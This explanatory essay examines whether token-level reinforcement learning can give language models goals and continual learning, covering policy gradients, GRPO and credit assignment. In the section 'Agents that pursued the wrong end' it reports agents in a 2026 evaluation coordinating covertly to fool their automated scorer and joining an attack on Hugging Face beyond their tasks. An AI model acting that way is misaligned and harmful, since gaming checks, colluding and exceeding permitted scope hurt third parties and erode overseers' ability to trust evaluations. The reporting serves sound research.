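# Can token-level reinforcement learning support continual, goal-directed learning in language models?

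## What is token-level reinforcement learning, and why might it not be enough?

A large language model is a neural network that reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Developers usually start with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token in a very large body of existing text. They then use post-training to make its answers more useful or more often correct. Much of post-training now relies on reinforcement learning (RL), a family of methods in which a system tries different actions and a numerical reward makes the successful ones more likely next time. RL for language models usually treats each token the model generates as one action, an approach called token-level reinforcement learning.

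According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, developers mostly scaled up pretraining until 2024, when they began to scale up RL that teaches models to write a chain of thought, the working that a model produces before its answer. In the podcast interview *Richard Sutton*, host Dwarkesh Patel cites the gold medal that such a model won at the International Mathematical Olympiad as the obvious success.

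Some researchers still doubt that token-level reinforcement learning can produce a system that pursues goals and keeps learning from experience, as a person does in the first months of a new job. Their reasons concern different parts of the method, so we describe the method first.

### From predicting text to earning reward

A language model's weights, $\theta$, are the numbers that training changes. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, $y_{<t}$, the model assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ to every possible next token $y_t$. RL researchers call $\pi_\theta$ a policy. The probability of a whole answer $y$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

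Pretraining adjusts $\theta$ to make the tokens of real documents more probable. For a document with tokens $w_1, w_2, \dots$ it minimises

$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(w_t \mid w_{<t}),$$

a sum that grows whenever the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. Every token in the document supplies its own target. The document also exists already, so nothing the model predicts has any effect on what follows.

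In RL the model writes the text itself. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a long technical guide, offers a plain picture of the process: an agent adds one token at a time to a page, looking each time at everything on it, and a judge scores the page when it is finished. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, write the same thing as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions:

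- The state $s_t$ is the prompt together with all the tokens generated so far.
- The action $a_t$ is the next token, one choice from a vocabulary of roughly 32,000 to 128,000.
- The transition appends that token to the text. Nothing about it is random.
- The reward is zero at every step until the model produces the token that ends its answer. At that point the whole answer receives a score $R(x, y)$.

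The score may come from a second model trained to imitate human preferences, or from a check, such as running a program against its tests. Most of what follows concerns outcome rewards, which score only the finished answer, rather than process rewards, which score intermediate steps.

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2026) note in *SeeUPO* that when a model uses tools or holds a conversation, the tools' outputs and the user's replies become part of the state, and the transition is no longer deterministic. The model's actions then affect what text arrives next, which matters for the argument about goals.

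The training objective is the expected reward:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[R(x,y)].$$

The model answers a prompt drawn from the collection $\mathcal{D}$, the answer is scored, and the scores are averaged over many repetitions. Training adjusts the model's weights to make this average as high as possible.

The judge may be a person or a piece of software, so there is usually no way to differentiate through it, and nobody can list every possible answer. A method from 1992, REINFORCE, gets round both problems. For a fixed prompt, $J$ is a sum over answers of probability times reward, and only the probability depends on $\theta$. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. That identity turns the sum back into an average over answers that the model itself writes, and because the logarithm of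 a product is a sum, the average splits into one term per token:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right].$$

Each term in the sum is the direction in which to move the weights to make one token more probable at its position in the text. The update adds these directions and multiplies the total by a single reward, $R$, so every term is scaled by the same amount.

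With rewards of 0 and 1 this formula only ever pushes probabilities up, which makes for noisy training. Practitioners therefore subtract a baseline, a typical score for the prompt. The subtraction does not bias the gradient as long as the baseline does not depend on the answer it adjusts: the probabilities of all answers must add up to one, so the directions that raise them cancel on average, and a constant multiple of zero is still zero. Han and Hu describe the common choice, in which the model answers the same prompt several times and the group's mean score serves as the baseline. (Including an answer's own score in the mean only rescales the update.)

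Suppose a model writes four answers to an arithmetic problem and one is right. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the mean is 0.25. Subtracting the mean gives the right answer 0.75 and each wrong answer −0.25. Hu and colleagues explain that token-level methods of this type then assign an answer's number to every token in it. A pointless aside in the right answer therefore gets the same 0.75 as the step that solved the problem, while a sound opening in a wrong answer gets −0.25. If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every number is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

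Ideally, we would know the advantage of each token, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, where $V(s)$ is the expected final reward from the current text and $Q(s,a)$ is the expected final reward after the model adds token $a$. An advantage of 0.3 means that adding the token raises the expected reward by 0.3. Working out these advantages, and so which earlier choices caused a later success, is the problem of credit assignment. Han and Hu point out that the advantage is often hard to estimate for language models, because doing so requires learning the value of every partial answer. Some algorithms train a second network, called a critic, to try to estimate these values. Others broadcast the same signal to every token.

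### Three senses of "token-level"

The phrase covers at least three separate ideas, and criticism of one often gets read as criticism of the others.

In one sense of "token-level", the model takes an action at each token. The alternative treats a complete response as a single action, which makes a one-turn task a contextual bandit, with one choice followed by one reward. For plain REINFORCE, with answers from the current model, the two descriptions give exactly the same update, as the step from product to sum above shows. They differ when the answers come from a slightly different copy of the model, which happens constantly in large training systems. Engineers then reweight the data by the ratio of the two copies' probabilities. Over a long answer, the product of these ratios can span several orders of magnitude. Single-token ratios vary less, but according to Han and Hu, they follow the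 gradient of a surrogate objective instead of $J$ itself. Much of the technical literature on "token-level versus sequence-level" RL is about this trade-off, which has little to do with whether a model can have goals.

Another idea is token-level credit, where each token receives its own evaluation. An algorithm can treat each token as an action without evaluating it separately. Hu and colleagues classify GRPO, a widely used method that compares answers within a group, as token-level, even though every token in an answer shares one score.

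In the decision process above, the state consists only of text, so a model that needs many steps to reach a conclusion has to write them out as tokens. Objections about whether people can grade or read a chain of thought concern this reliance on written reasoning. They would take a different form for a model that reasoned in hidden vectors and emitted tokens only at the end, even if its training still treated every emitted token as an action.

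### What would count as continual learning

Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues (2025) remark in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* that continual reinforcement learning (RL) has no consensus definition. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) offer the most precise candidate in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*. Informally, a problem is continual RL if "the best agents never stop learning".

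Abel and colleagues formalize this using a basis, which is a set of fixed ways of behaving. A learning rule picks one member of the set after each new piece of experience. An agent is a continual learner, relative to that basis, if we can describe everything it does as switching among the members and it never settles into behaving like one member for good. A problem is a continual RL problem if every optimal agent for it is a continual learner in this sense.

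Abel and colleagues use the example of a small grid world with ten hidden versions, each with its own best strategy. At every step, the world has a 0.001 probability of switching versions without notice. They ran the same learning algorithm in two forms, one with a constant learning rate of 0.1 and one whose learning rate shrank to zero. Averaged over 250 runs, the form that kept learning earned more reward. The result is unsurprising, as they say, but it shows the kind of problem the definition covers, where an agent that stops learning does worse.

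The definition is awkward because whether an agent counts as learning depends on the choice of basis, a result that Abel and colleagues prove and discuss openly. If the basis is all possible settings of a language model's weights, a deployed model with frozen weights has stopped learning, because it is already one member of that set. If the basis is instead all rules that look only at the latest message, the same model moves from one rule to another as the conversation goes on, and it looks like a learner for as long as it keeps moving. Abel and colleagues reply that practice limits the choice, since engineers build a particular network and update procedure, which makes the weights a natural basis. That answer is reasonable for most of RL, but for language models it comes close to deciding in advance that learning from context does not count.

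Continual learning here means that an agent keeps improving through its own experience for as long as it operates, with no separate final training phase. This is more demanding than never settling, which an agent could do by cycling through bad strategies forever. The improvement must also last, which includes keeping the abilities the agent already had. Wolfe's survey of recent work, *Continual Learning with RL for LLMs*, makes this an explicit requirement because networks that train on new material tend to lose old abilities, a failure known as catastrophic forgetting.

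Elelimy and colleagues give another reason to suspect that ordinary RL is a poor starting point. They list four conventions in the field that fit badly with learning that never ends: modelling the world as a Markov decision process, aiming for a finished policy, judging performance by the expected sum of rewards, and testing in environments that restart in episodes. RL for language models follows all four. The group baseline depends on restarts because it needs several answers from the same starting point. That is easy with a mathematics problem, but a person who has emailed a client cannot go back and send three other versions to compare the replies.

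### Learning in the weights and learning in the context

A language model can improve in two ways. Training changes its weights, and the change persists in every later conversation. In in-context learning, the weights stay fixed and the model improves by using the text in front of it. In Patel's everyday example, a model starts on a problem, writes that its approach is wrong, and tries another. The lesson disappears when the conversation ends, unless someone saves it as a note and loads the note into a later context.

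Whether notes and long contexts amount to real learning is one of the main disputes in the subject. When the interviewers in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* suggested that assistants already learn through memories and context, Sutton answered, "Their weights never change." That is correct for a standard deployed model, but as an argument it depends on the assumption that only changes to the weights count as learning, which is the point in dispute.

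### What would count as pursuing a goal

Here, a system is goal-directed if it chooses actions for their effect on a later outcome and changes them when they don't produce that outcome. This follows *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which defines an agent, roughly, as something that would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects. For example, if a site rejects the card while a model is booking a train ticket, a goal-directed system tries another card or another site, or reports the problem. A system that has only learned what bookings look like may carry on and say the ticket is booked.

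Adapting one's policy can refer to what happens during training or to how the finished model behaves. RL training adapts the policy in the sense that a different reward would have produced different weights. This shows that the training process and the model, taken together, are goal-directed. It doesn't show whether the finished model, running on fixed weights, will change its approach when its actions stop working. A critic and a defender can think they disagree when each is right about a different sense of adaptation.

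A model may also fail a test of goal-directedness because it lacks skill, not because it lacks a goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) accounts for this by measuring how far a model uses the capabilities it has towards a given goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studies a model that navigates a grid. It examines how the model behaves when the researchers alter the grid or add goals, and probes the model's internal activations for its map of the grid, its distance from the goal and its planned moves. None of these tests requires the model to learn anything that outlasts the task. Pursuing goals and learning continually are separate abilities, and a system could have either without the other. The argument below is that both are missing, and the evidence is different for each.

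### The argument in five steps

The argument below is reconstructed from several authors' criticisms, and a person cited for one step may not accept the others.

1. The training gives the model no real goal. In pretraining the model matches text that it cannot influence, and Sutton, a founder of modern RL, denies in Patel's interview that next-token prediction is a substantive goal at all, though he allows that a model can have the goal of finding a proof. To reach the full conclusion an advocate has to add that later rewards do not repair the defect, since they only make certain tokens more probable.

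2. One reward at the end carries too little information about which tokens mattered. A pass or fail is at most one bit, and it may have to cover an answer of many thousands of tokens. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy is the best-known voice for this complaint.

3. Chains of thought resist supervision, so no richer signal is available. The natural cure for step 2 would be to score the reasoning as it goes along. But *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) observes that in tasks such as mathematical reasoning it is often difficult, costly or even infeasible to define a reward for each token. A grader who works from the written reasoning must also assume that it reflects how the model reached its answer.

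4. Nothing that the model learns after deployment accumulates. What it picks up in context goes when the context goes, and its weights do not move; the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes defends a version of the claim about context. The step matters because of what Elelimy and colleagues, following earlier work, call the big world hypothesis: the world is so much richer than any agent's capacity to represent it that even an unchanging world will keep surprising the agent, and no fixed policy will do for long.

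5. RL only reselects what pretraining supplied. The update raises or lowers the probability of answers that the model has actually produced, so a strategy that it never tries can never earn a reward. More RL would then sharpen existing habits without adding the missing ones.

From these it is supposed to follow that token-level RL will not yield a system that both pursues goals and keeps learning.

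Step 1 supports the claim about goals and step 4 supports the claim about continual learning, and either step could be wrong without undermining the other. Steps 2 and 3 depend on each other, because a poor final signal is much less of a problem if there is a good intermediate one. They are also hard to reconcile with a strong version of step 1, because saying that credit for an outcome reaches the wrong tokens assumes that there is an outcome for the model to aim at.

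Step 4 applies to any model whose weights are frozen at deployment, including one trained with each whole response as a single action and one trained without RL. Someone who finds step 4 the most convincing part of the argument is objecting to freezing the weights.

Step 5 depends on the unstated premise that the abilities in question are missing from the pretrained model or too rare for RL to find. Human writing contains many examples of people pursuing aims, noticing mistakes and trying again. If pretraining already supplies some of that behavior, reselecting it might be enough. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues study a simplified case in *How reinforcement learning after next-token prediction facilitates learning*. Their training data mix short and long chains of thought for a single task, such as deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, and they show mathematically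 how RL improves on next-token prediction. The long chains are in the data before RL begins, so in this setting a model can learn to do the task better even if RL only reselects what is already there.

### How strong a conclusion?

People who accept some or all of these steps draw conclusions of quite different strength from them.

The boldest claim is that token-level RL cannot produce such a system in principle, whatever the computing power and however good the rewards. The mathematics gives little support for this. In step 2, if a token makes no difference to the outcome, its share of the broadcast reward is noise that averages to zero over many samples, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline does not bias the update. With enough fresh answers, the averaged update points in a direction that increases expected reward, even though no single answer reveals which tokens deserved the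 credit. Step 4 doesn't show impossibility either, since nothing in the policy-gradient formula requires the updates to stop at deployment. If a developer kept applying them and the model never settled, it would meet Abel and colleagues' definition with the weights as the basis. Step 5 is closer to a principled limit, but a standard language model gives every token some probability above zero, so no answer is strictly impossible. An argument for impossibility therefore has to rest mainly on step 1, and so on an account of what a goal is.

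A more moderate conclusion is that the method could work but would cost too much. If success needs a hundred particular tokens and the model gives each a probability of one half, it will succeed about once in $10^{30}$ attempts. The chance of success is above zero, but nobody could afford the computing for that many attempts. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative makes this kind of argument by comparing how much a model can learn from each token in pretraining and in RL. The argument depends on quantities that better starting models, better graders or cheaper computing could change, so a serious version has to give numbers.

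The most modest conclusion is that current methods have not achieved continual, goal-directed learning. Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning* makes this point about models that would update their own parameters after noticing how they had failed. It argues that major gains there would require an algorithmic innovation far less predictable than the one behind reasoning models, which came from pushing much harder on chain-of-thought methods that already looked promising. This forecast leaves open the possibility that the innovation will be another form of token-level RL.

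## Can rewards on tokens give a model a goal?

Sutton made the fullest case for step 1, that the training gives the model no real goal, in his September 2025 interview with Patel.

### From no goal to nothing to learn

Sutton adopts computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. On this view, a system without goals is only behaving, however complicated its behavior. When Patel proposes next-token prediction as the model's goal, Sutton answers that a goal has to involve changing the world: "Tokens come at you, and if you predict them, you don't influence them."

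Without a goal, no reply is better than another, so there is no right thing to say. Sutton uses this against the popular idea that pretraining gives a model a good prior, a sensible starting point for later learning from experience. He says a prior is an initial belief about some truth, and the language-model setup never defines a truth for the belief to be about. Continual learning also fails without a goal, because an agent that learns during ordinary operation needs some way to tell what worked as it operates.

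Sutton also objects that a language model predicts what a person would say rather than what the world will do in response to an action. Patel replies that a model can forecast a user's reply if asked. Sutton accepts that the model will answer, but he says it will not be surprised when the user does something else, because nothing in the model changes as a result.

This is right about the pretraining loss, but not necessarily about the network that training produces. A commenter on a forum post by gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, argues that a model trained only to predict text still ends up somewhat goal-directed, since it has to simulate goal-directed people to predict what they write. The commenter expects RL on the model's own samples to strengthen this tendency, with some loss of variety. Sutton would presumably say that imitating a person with a goal is not having one. But if the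 test is whether a system changes its actions when they stop working, a good enough imitation of a person who does that will pass.

### What Sutton concedes about RL

Patel then asks why RL could not be extended to other domains, since the model that won Olympiad gold seems to have the goal of getting problems right. Sutton replies that mathematics is a special case. Working out the consequences of assumptions is computation, much like standard planning, and "there they can have a goal to find the proof". In the empirical world, he says, an agent has to learn the consequences of its actions.

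This concession weakens the argument that a model without a goal has nothing to learn, because a checker that scores the answer gives the model a right thing to do. The concession is also hard to limit to mathematics. Later in the same interview, Sutton says that the reward function is arbitrary, and might be winning for a chess player or something to do with nuts for a squirrel. A McGill University lecture on the "reward is enough" hypothesis, which Sutton, David Silver and two colleagues put forward in 2021, likewise presents rewards as a flexible way to represent goals. On that account, getting a program to pass its tests counts as a goal too.

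Sutton's contrast between computing and finding out still holds, but a coding agent doesn't fit clearly on either side of it. The agent runs a program, gets an error it did not foresee, and tries something else, which looks like learning a consequence. When Patel brings up coding agents, Sutton responds with a different argument, that gradient descent will find a solution to the problems in the training set but nothing in the algorithm favours a solution that generalises well. That may be true, but he says it of deep learning in general, so it would also count against most of the alternatives.

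His point about ordinary operation is harder to answer. Many of the rewards that developers use in training are unavailable afterwards. Mathematics problems in the training set come with an answer key, which users' problems usually lack. A coding agent can still run tests, but an agent that drafts a letter of condolence may never find out how the recipient felt about it. RL can therefore give a model something to aim at and still leave it without a signal to learn from once people are using it. Whether developers could keep updating the weights if they had such a signal is a separate question, discussed later.

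In 2025, Silver and Sutton proposed an "era of experience" in which agents would live in one long stream of experience instead of short, separate conversations. The agents would observe and act on their environment directly, as well as through dialogue with people. Their rewards would come from measurable effects in that environment, whereas today a person often judges an answer before anyone has tried it. They would also plan in terms of what they had experienced. In the interview, Sutton describes the same stream as sensation, action and reward, repeating for a lifetime. He says all of the agent's knowledge consists of claims about the stream, which the agent can test against later parts of it.

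Silver and Sutton's proposal is more compatible with current methods than the interview suggests. According to TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, they date the new era from AlphaProof, a 2024 Google DeepMind system that earned an Olympiad medal after RL in continual interaction with a formal proof checker. Their founding example is therefore a system that learns from checked outcomes. The proposal is also vague about how an agent gets its goal. *Experience Is More Than Reward* notes that Silver and Sutton want a high-level human objective to select and combine signals from the environment into a reward, and criticizes them for not explaining how. Someone has to decide which observations count, and which take priority when they conflict, before the agent has a goal at all. That decision is no easier for an agent that acts in a continuous stream of experience than for one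 that writes answers.

### Why one token at a time is not short-sighted

Choosing one token at a time does not limit a model to goals about the next token, and the policy gradient shows why.

Suppose that at some point in an answer the model must choose token A or token B. Answers that go through A succeed 20% of the time and answers that go through B succeed 80% of the time, but the model picks B with probability only 0.1. Its expected reward is

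$$J = 0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.26.$$

The network produces a raw score for each token, called a logit, and a function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. For a softmax, the gradient of $J$ with respect to B's logit $z_B$ is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_B} = \pi(B)\,\bigl(Q(B) - J\bigr) = 0.1 \times (0.8 - 0.26) = 0.054.$$

The same formula gives $0.9 \times (0.2 - 0.26) = -0.054$ for A. So B's probability goes up and A's goes down, even though choosing B brought no immediate reward and the reward may have arrived thousands of tokens later.

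Nobody has to know B's 80% success rate in advance. Out of 1,000 sampled answers, about 100 will go through B, and about 80 of those will succeed. Of the 900 that go through A, about 180 will succeed. The mean score is 0.26, so the B answers average 0.54 above it and the A answers 0.06 below it, and the update makes B more likely and A less likely. In pretraining, if human writers picked B one time in ten, the loss is lowest when the model does the same, regardless of what happened to the writers afterwards. Sutton's complaint applies to pretraining, but not to training with a reward that depends on the outcome.

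Distance alone doesn't weaken a reward's effect on earlier tokens either, because the objective given earlier for language models has no discount. A reward at the end of a long answer counts as much for the first token as for the last. Many other RL systems do discount later rewards, and with a discount of 0.99 per token, a reward 1,000 tokens away would be worth about 0.00004 of its value. Distance does add noise, because everything the model writes in between also affects the result. Credit is hard to assign over long answers largely because of this noise.

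Sutton tells Patel that temporal-difference learning is the standard way to handle very distant goals, such as building a startup that might pay off after ten years. The agent learns a value function, a running prediction of the long-term outcome. When a chess player captures a piece, the prediction of winning goes up, and that increase immediately rewards the capture. The same method can be applied to tokens. Some language-model algorithms train critics, which are value functions, but methods that rely on a group average don't learn one.

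The effect of training also depends on how often the model already picks B and on how heavily it is penalised for changing. In this example the gradient on B equals $0.6\,p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of picking B, so the gradient would be about 90 times smaller if the model picked B once in a thousand times. *Reflections on Richard Sutton's Interview* describes RL in post-training as giving the policy a goal, but adds that developers who train on human feedback normally subtract a penalty, $\beta$ times a measure of how far the model has drifted from the original. With that penalty, the best achievable odds of B over A are the original odds multiplied by $e^{(0.8-0.2)/\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the model ends up choosing B about 98% of the time. If $\beta$ is 1, the model still mostly imitates, with a slight preference for what works, and chooses B about 17% of the time.

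### Planning inside the text

The calculation above is about training. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of networks, have asked whether a trained model looks ahead while it writes. Much of the work on this question uses rhyme.

In one test, a model must complete a couplet whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A writer could improvise the second line word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end, or plan it by choosing "rabbit" first and building the line towards it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that researchers at Anthropic examined Claude 3.5 Haiku on a variant of this prompt in 2025 and found internal representations of both "rabbit" and "habit" active at the first position after the prompt, before the model had written the second line.

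Later work has found evidence of planning in more models and applied stricter tests. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports implicit planning on rhymes and question answering in 23 open-weight models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. To count as planning, a representation formed early must help cause a later word, and the intermediate words must make that word more likely. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) links the ability to model size. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes between finding the coming rhyme in a hidden state, which shows only that the information is present, and showing that the state affects the output. The stricter test replaces the hidden state with one from a run that was heading for a different rhyme, and checks whether the output switches to that rhyme.

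So a model that emits one token at a time can still compute further ahead. But the plans in these experiments span only a line of verse or a short answer, and none of this work attributes them to RL. Pretraining alone could produce them, because the loss on a rhyming word sends gradients back through the hidden states at earlier positions, and a network that prepares the rhyme early will predict it better. A goal-directed system could use this kind of planning, but a system that pursued no goal beyond the end of the line could also have it.

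### Longer tasks

In forum debates in 2025, sceptics pointed to how models behaved. One participant said language models were really bad at agency, noting that Claude had made terrible decisions when it ran a small vending business and that no model had finished a Pokémon game without help that people adjusted along the way. Another said that asking models to think step by step had improved their reasoning almost from the start, but nobody had found a similar trick for making them pursue goals, and took this as a sign that they lacked the ability. Opponents replied that long reasoning had appeared only after RL on checkable tasks, and that developers had barely begun to train agents this way.

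METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) gave the sceptics some support. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step. It proposed a measure called the time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, has the agent attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%.

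The length of the tasks that models can finish has grown very quickly. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, can finish tasks that take a person about 12 hours with 50% reliability (confidence interval 5 to 61 hours), and tasks that take about 70 minutes with 80% reliability. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. Citing The Information's coverage of that update, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

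A long horizon is indirect evidence of goal pursuit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent can work alone. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. Still, METR's typical multi-hour task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. A system probably could not complete such a task without changing course when its actions fail.

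The tasks are also tidier than most work, because they are self-contained and a program can score most of them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays an account of METR adding tasks that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

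OpenAI's internal figures support the same conclusion. The Russian-language news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) says that the company's agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models. OpenAI cautions that staff may have changed which tasks they give the agents. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such figures to argue that METR's chart badly overstates what agents can do in real work, and that the gap is growing.

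One of the 2025 sceptics had said that a time horizon of 8 to 16 hours on realistic software tasks would change their mind. Models have passed that threshold on METR's tasks, but an agent that succeeds on 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks from OpenAI's own research work has not reached it. I still think the blanket claim that language models are very bad at agency is out of date, because even the lower success rates nearly tripled on the longer tasks in about half a year. Models remain weak mostly on tasks whose outcomes are hard to check. I would expect roughly that pattern if reward had supplied much of their goal pursuit, though success on those tasks is also the hardest to measure.

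### Agents that pursued the wrong end

A participant in the 2025 debate wrote that if the models' failures came from misdirected aims rather than missing ability, we would expect to see behaviour that looked agentic but was not what anyone wanted.

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a large cybersecurity evaluation in which each agent was meant to work alone. Many agents had tasks that were, by mistake, impossible to complete as specified. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and spent several days on joint projects to fool the automated scorer into giving them a passing score. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside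 their tasks. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, too much to read by hand, and say they relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable.

Over days, those agents chose actions for their effect on a later outcome and looked for another route when one closed, which meets the definition of goal-directed behaviour. A commenter on *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra's personal account of the investigation, suggests more modestly that the system was trying very hard to complete the task, and that communicating or hiding information were useful ways to do it. This reading doesn't help Sutton's side, since trying very hard to complete a task is pursuing a goal. It also doesn't account for Cotra's report that some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group, which is odd behaviour for a system pursuing only its own passing score.

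We don't know how much of this came from RL. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, one of METR's questions for such cases is whether investigators can trace the misbehaviour to particular RL runs that reinforced it. Until someone does, the incident is good evidence that language models can pursue a goal persistently, but weaker evidence about where that persistence came from.

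### One task or a lasting goal

None of these agents had to keep a goal after its run ended. The ticket-booking model, for example, no longer has the goal of booking the ticket once the conversation closes. But people usually use "goal" to mean something that a person still holds next month and that makes today's tedious work worthwhile.

The usual training objective doesn't reward a model for pursuing a goal across tasks. $J$ averages the reward over separate answers and has no term for how one answer affects the next task, so a model gains nothing by writing careful notes that would help only in a later conversation. Training can still produce a lasting disposition. If it makes a model inclined to seek a passing score, that inclination is stored in the weights, and every copy of the model has it on every task until the weights change. This is in one respect steadier than a human ambition,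 but it is an inclination to pursue whatever the current task seems to reward, and the model doesn't carry unfinished work from one task to the next.

The Hugging Face agents came closer to carrying an aim over. Cotra describes projects that outlasted several agent "lifetimes" because new agents found the messages of earlier ones and continued their work. The aim persisted in a shared record outside any single model, but it also depended on agents continuing to run. Many runs stopped early on July 12, and by the end of the next day activity on the message board had dropped sharply.

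An episode made of tokens can be long. A developer could define one that covers a month of work across many tasks and give the reward at the end, and the policy gradient would still be valid. Training could then reinforce taking notes, or accepting a poor result on Monday for a better one on Friday. However, the model would receive only one reward a month, for millions of tokens.

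## How can one reward at the end teach thousands of token choices?

Giving one reward for a month of work is an extreme version of how language models are already trained. Zhang's survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), which covers 69 papers on credit assignment, gives typical lengths of about 500 tokens for a simple word problem, 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics, and 100,000 to more than 500,000 for an agent that works over 10 to 100 turns. Each may end in a single pass or fail. Step 2 of the argument is that such a signal carries too little information about which tokens mattered. To judge that, we need to look at the signal's effect over many answers.

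### Eight answers to one question

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which does not use a critic, the second network that estimates how well an unfinished answer is going. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this saves the memory that another copy of the model would take up. In exchange, developers usually sample many more answers per question, and *DeepSeekMath* used 64.

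For each question, GRPO scores a group of answers and gives answer $i$ the advantage

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's reward and the mean and standard deviation come from the group. Every token in the answer gets this same number.

Suppose the model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice. With rewards of 1 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$. Each right answer gets $0.75/0.433 = +1.73$, and each wrong answer gets $-0.25/0.433 = -0.58$. The total effect on a piece of text depends on which answers contain it:

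| Text | Right answers containing it | Wrong answers containing it | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler, such as "let's see" | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| A useful step | 2 | 1 | +2.89 |
| A common error | 1 | 4 | −0.58 |
| A rare error in an answer that came out right | 1 | 0 | +1.73 |

GRPO makes the useful step more probable because the step appears more often in answers that succeed, without ever identifying it as useful. The rare error also becomes more probable, and nothing in this batch corrects that. If the error lowers the chance of success, answers that contain it will fail more often than the rest over many batches, and its average advantage will become negative.

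The sums are exact for a token that opens all eight answers, because the model chose it in the same context each time, but they are approximate for later tokens. The contexts differ there, so the pushes on "let's see" point in similar but not identical directions and cancel only roughly.

Two details of GRPO also disturb the balance. First, the formula in *DeepSeekMath* divides each answer's contribution by its length. If the right answers in the example are 1,000 tokens long and the wrong ones 3,000, a filler phrase that occurs once in each receives $2 \times 1.73/1000 - 6 \times 0.58/3000$, or about +0.002, so it is reinforced only because the wrong answers were longer. Second, GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. When only one answer in 64 is right, this gives that answer an advantage of about +7.9, even if it was a lucky guess. Hu and colleagues point out that this division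 introduces bias, and some later variants of GRPO leave it out.

### Supervision through a straw

Andrej Karpathy finds this procedure crude. In Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he imagines a model that makes a hundred attempts at a mathematics problem and gets three right. Training then raises the probability of everything in those three attempts, including the wrong turns the model took before it recovered. He calls this "sucking supervision through a straw" because the model may work for a minute and get back only one number, which training spreads over the entire attempt. A person who had solved the problem would review the work and decide which parts had gone well, but according to Karpathy, nothing in current language models does this.

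This account is accurate for the three right answers but less complete for the 97 failures, which make many of the same wrong alleys less likely. Karpathy knows the standard reply, that the estimate is noisy but right on average, and answers that the noise is the problem. So the disagreement is about how much noise there is.

Suppose a choice appears in half of the answers and raises the chance of success by one percentage point, from about 25% to 26%. The reward of a single answer has a standard deviation of about 0.43. With $n$ answers, the difference in average reward between those that make the choice and those that don't has a standard error of about $0.87/\sqrt{n}$. It takes around 7,500 answers for this error to shrink to one percentage point, the size of the effect. By the same rough calculation, if the choice raised the chance of success by 50 points, the error would match the effect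 after three answers.

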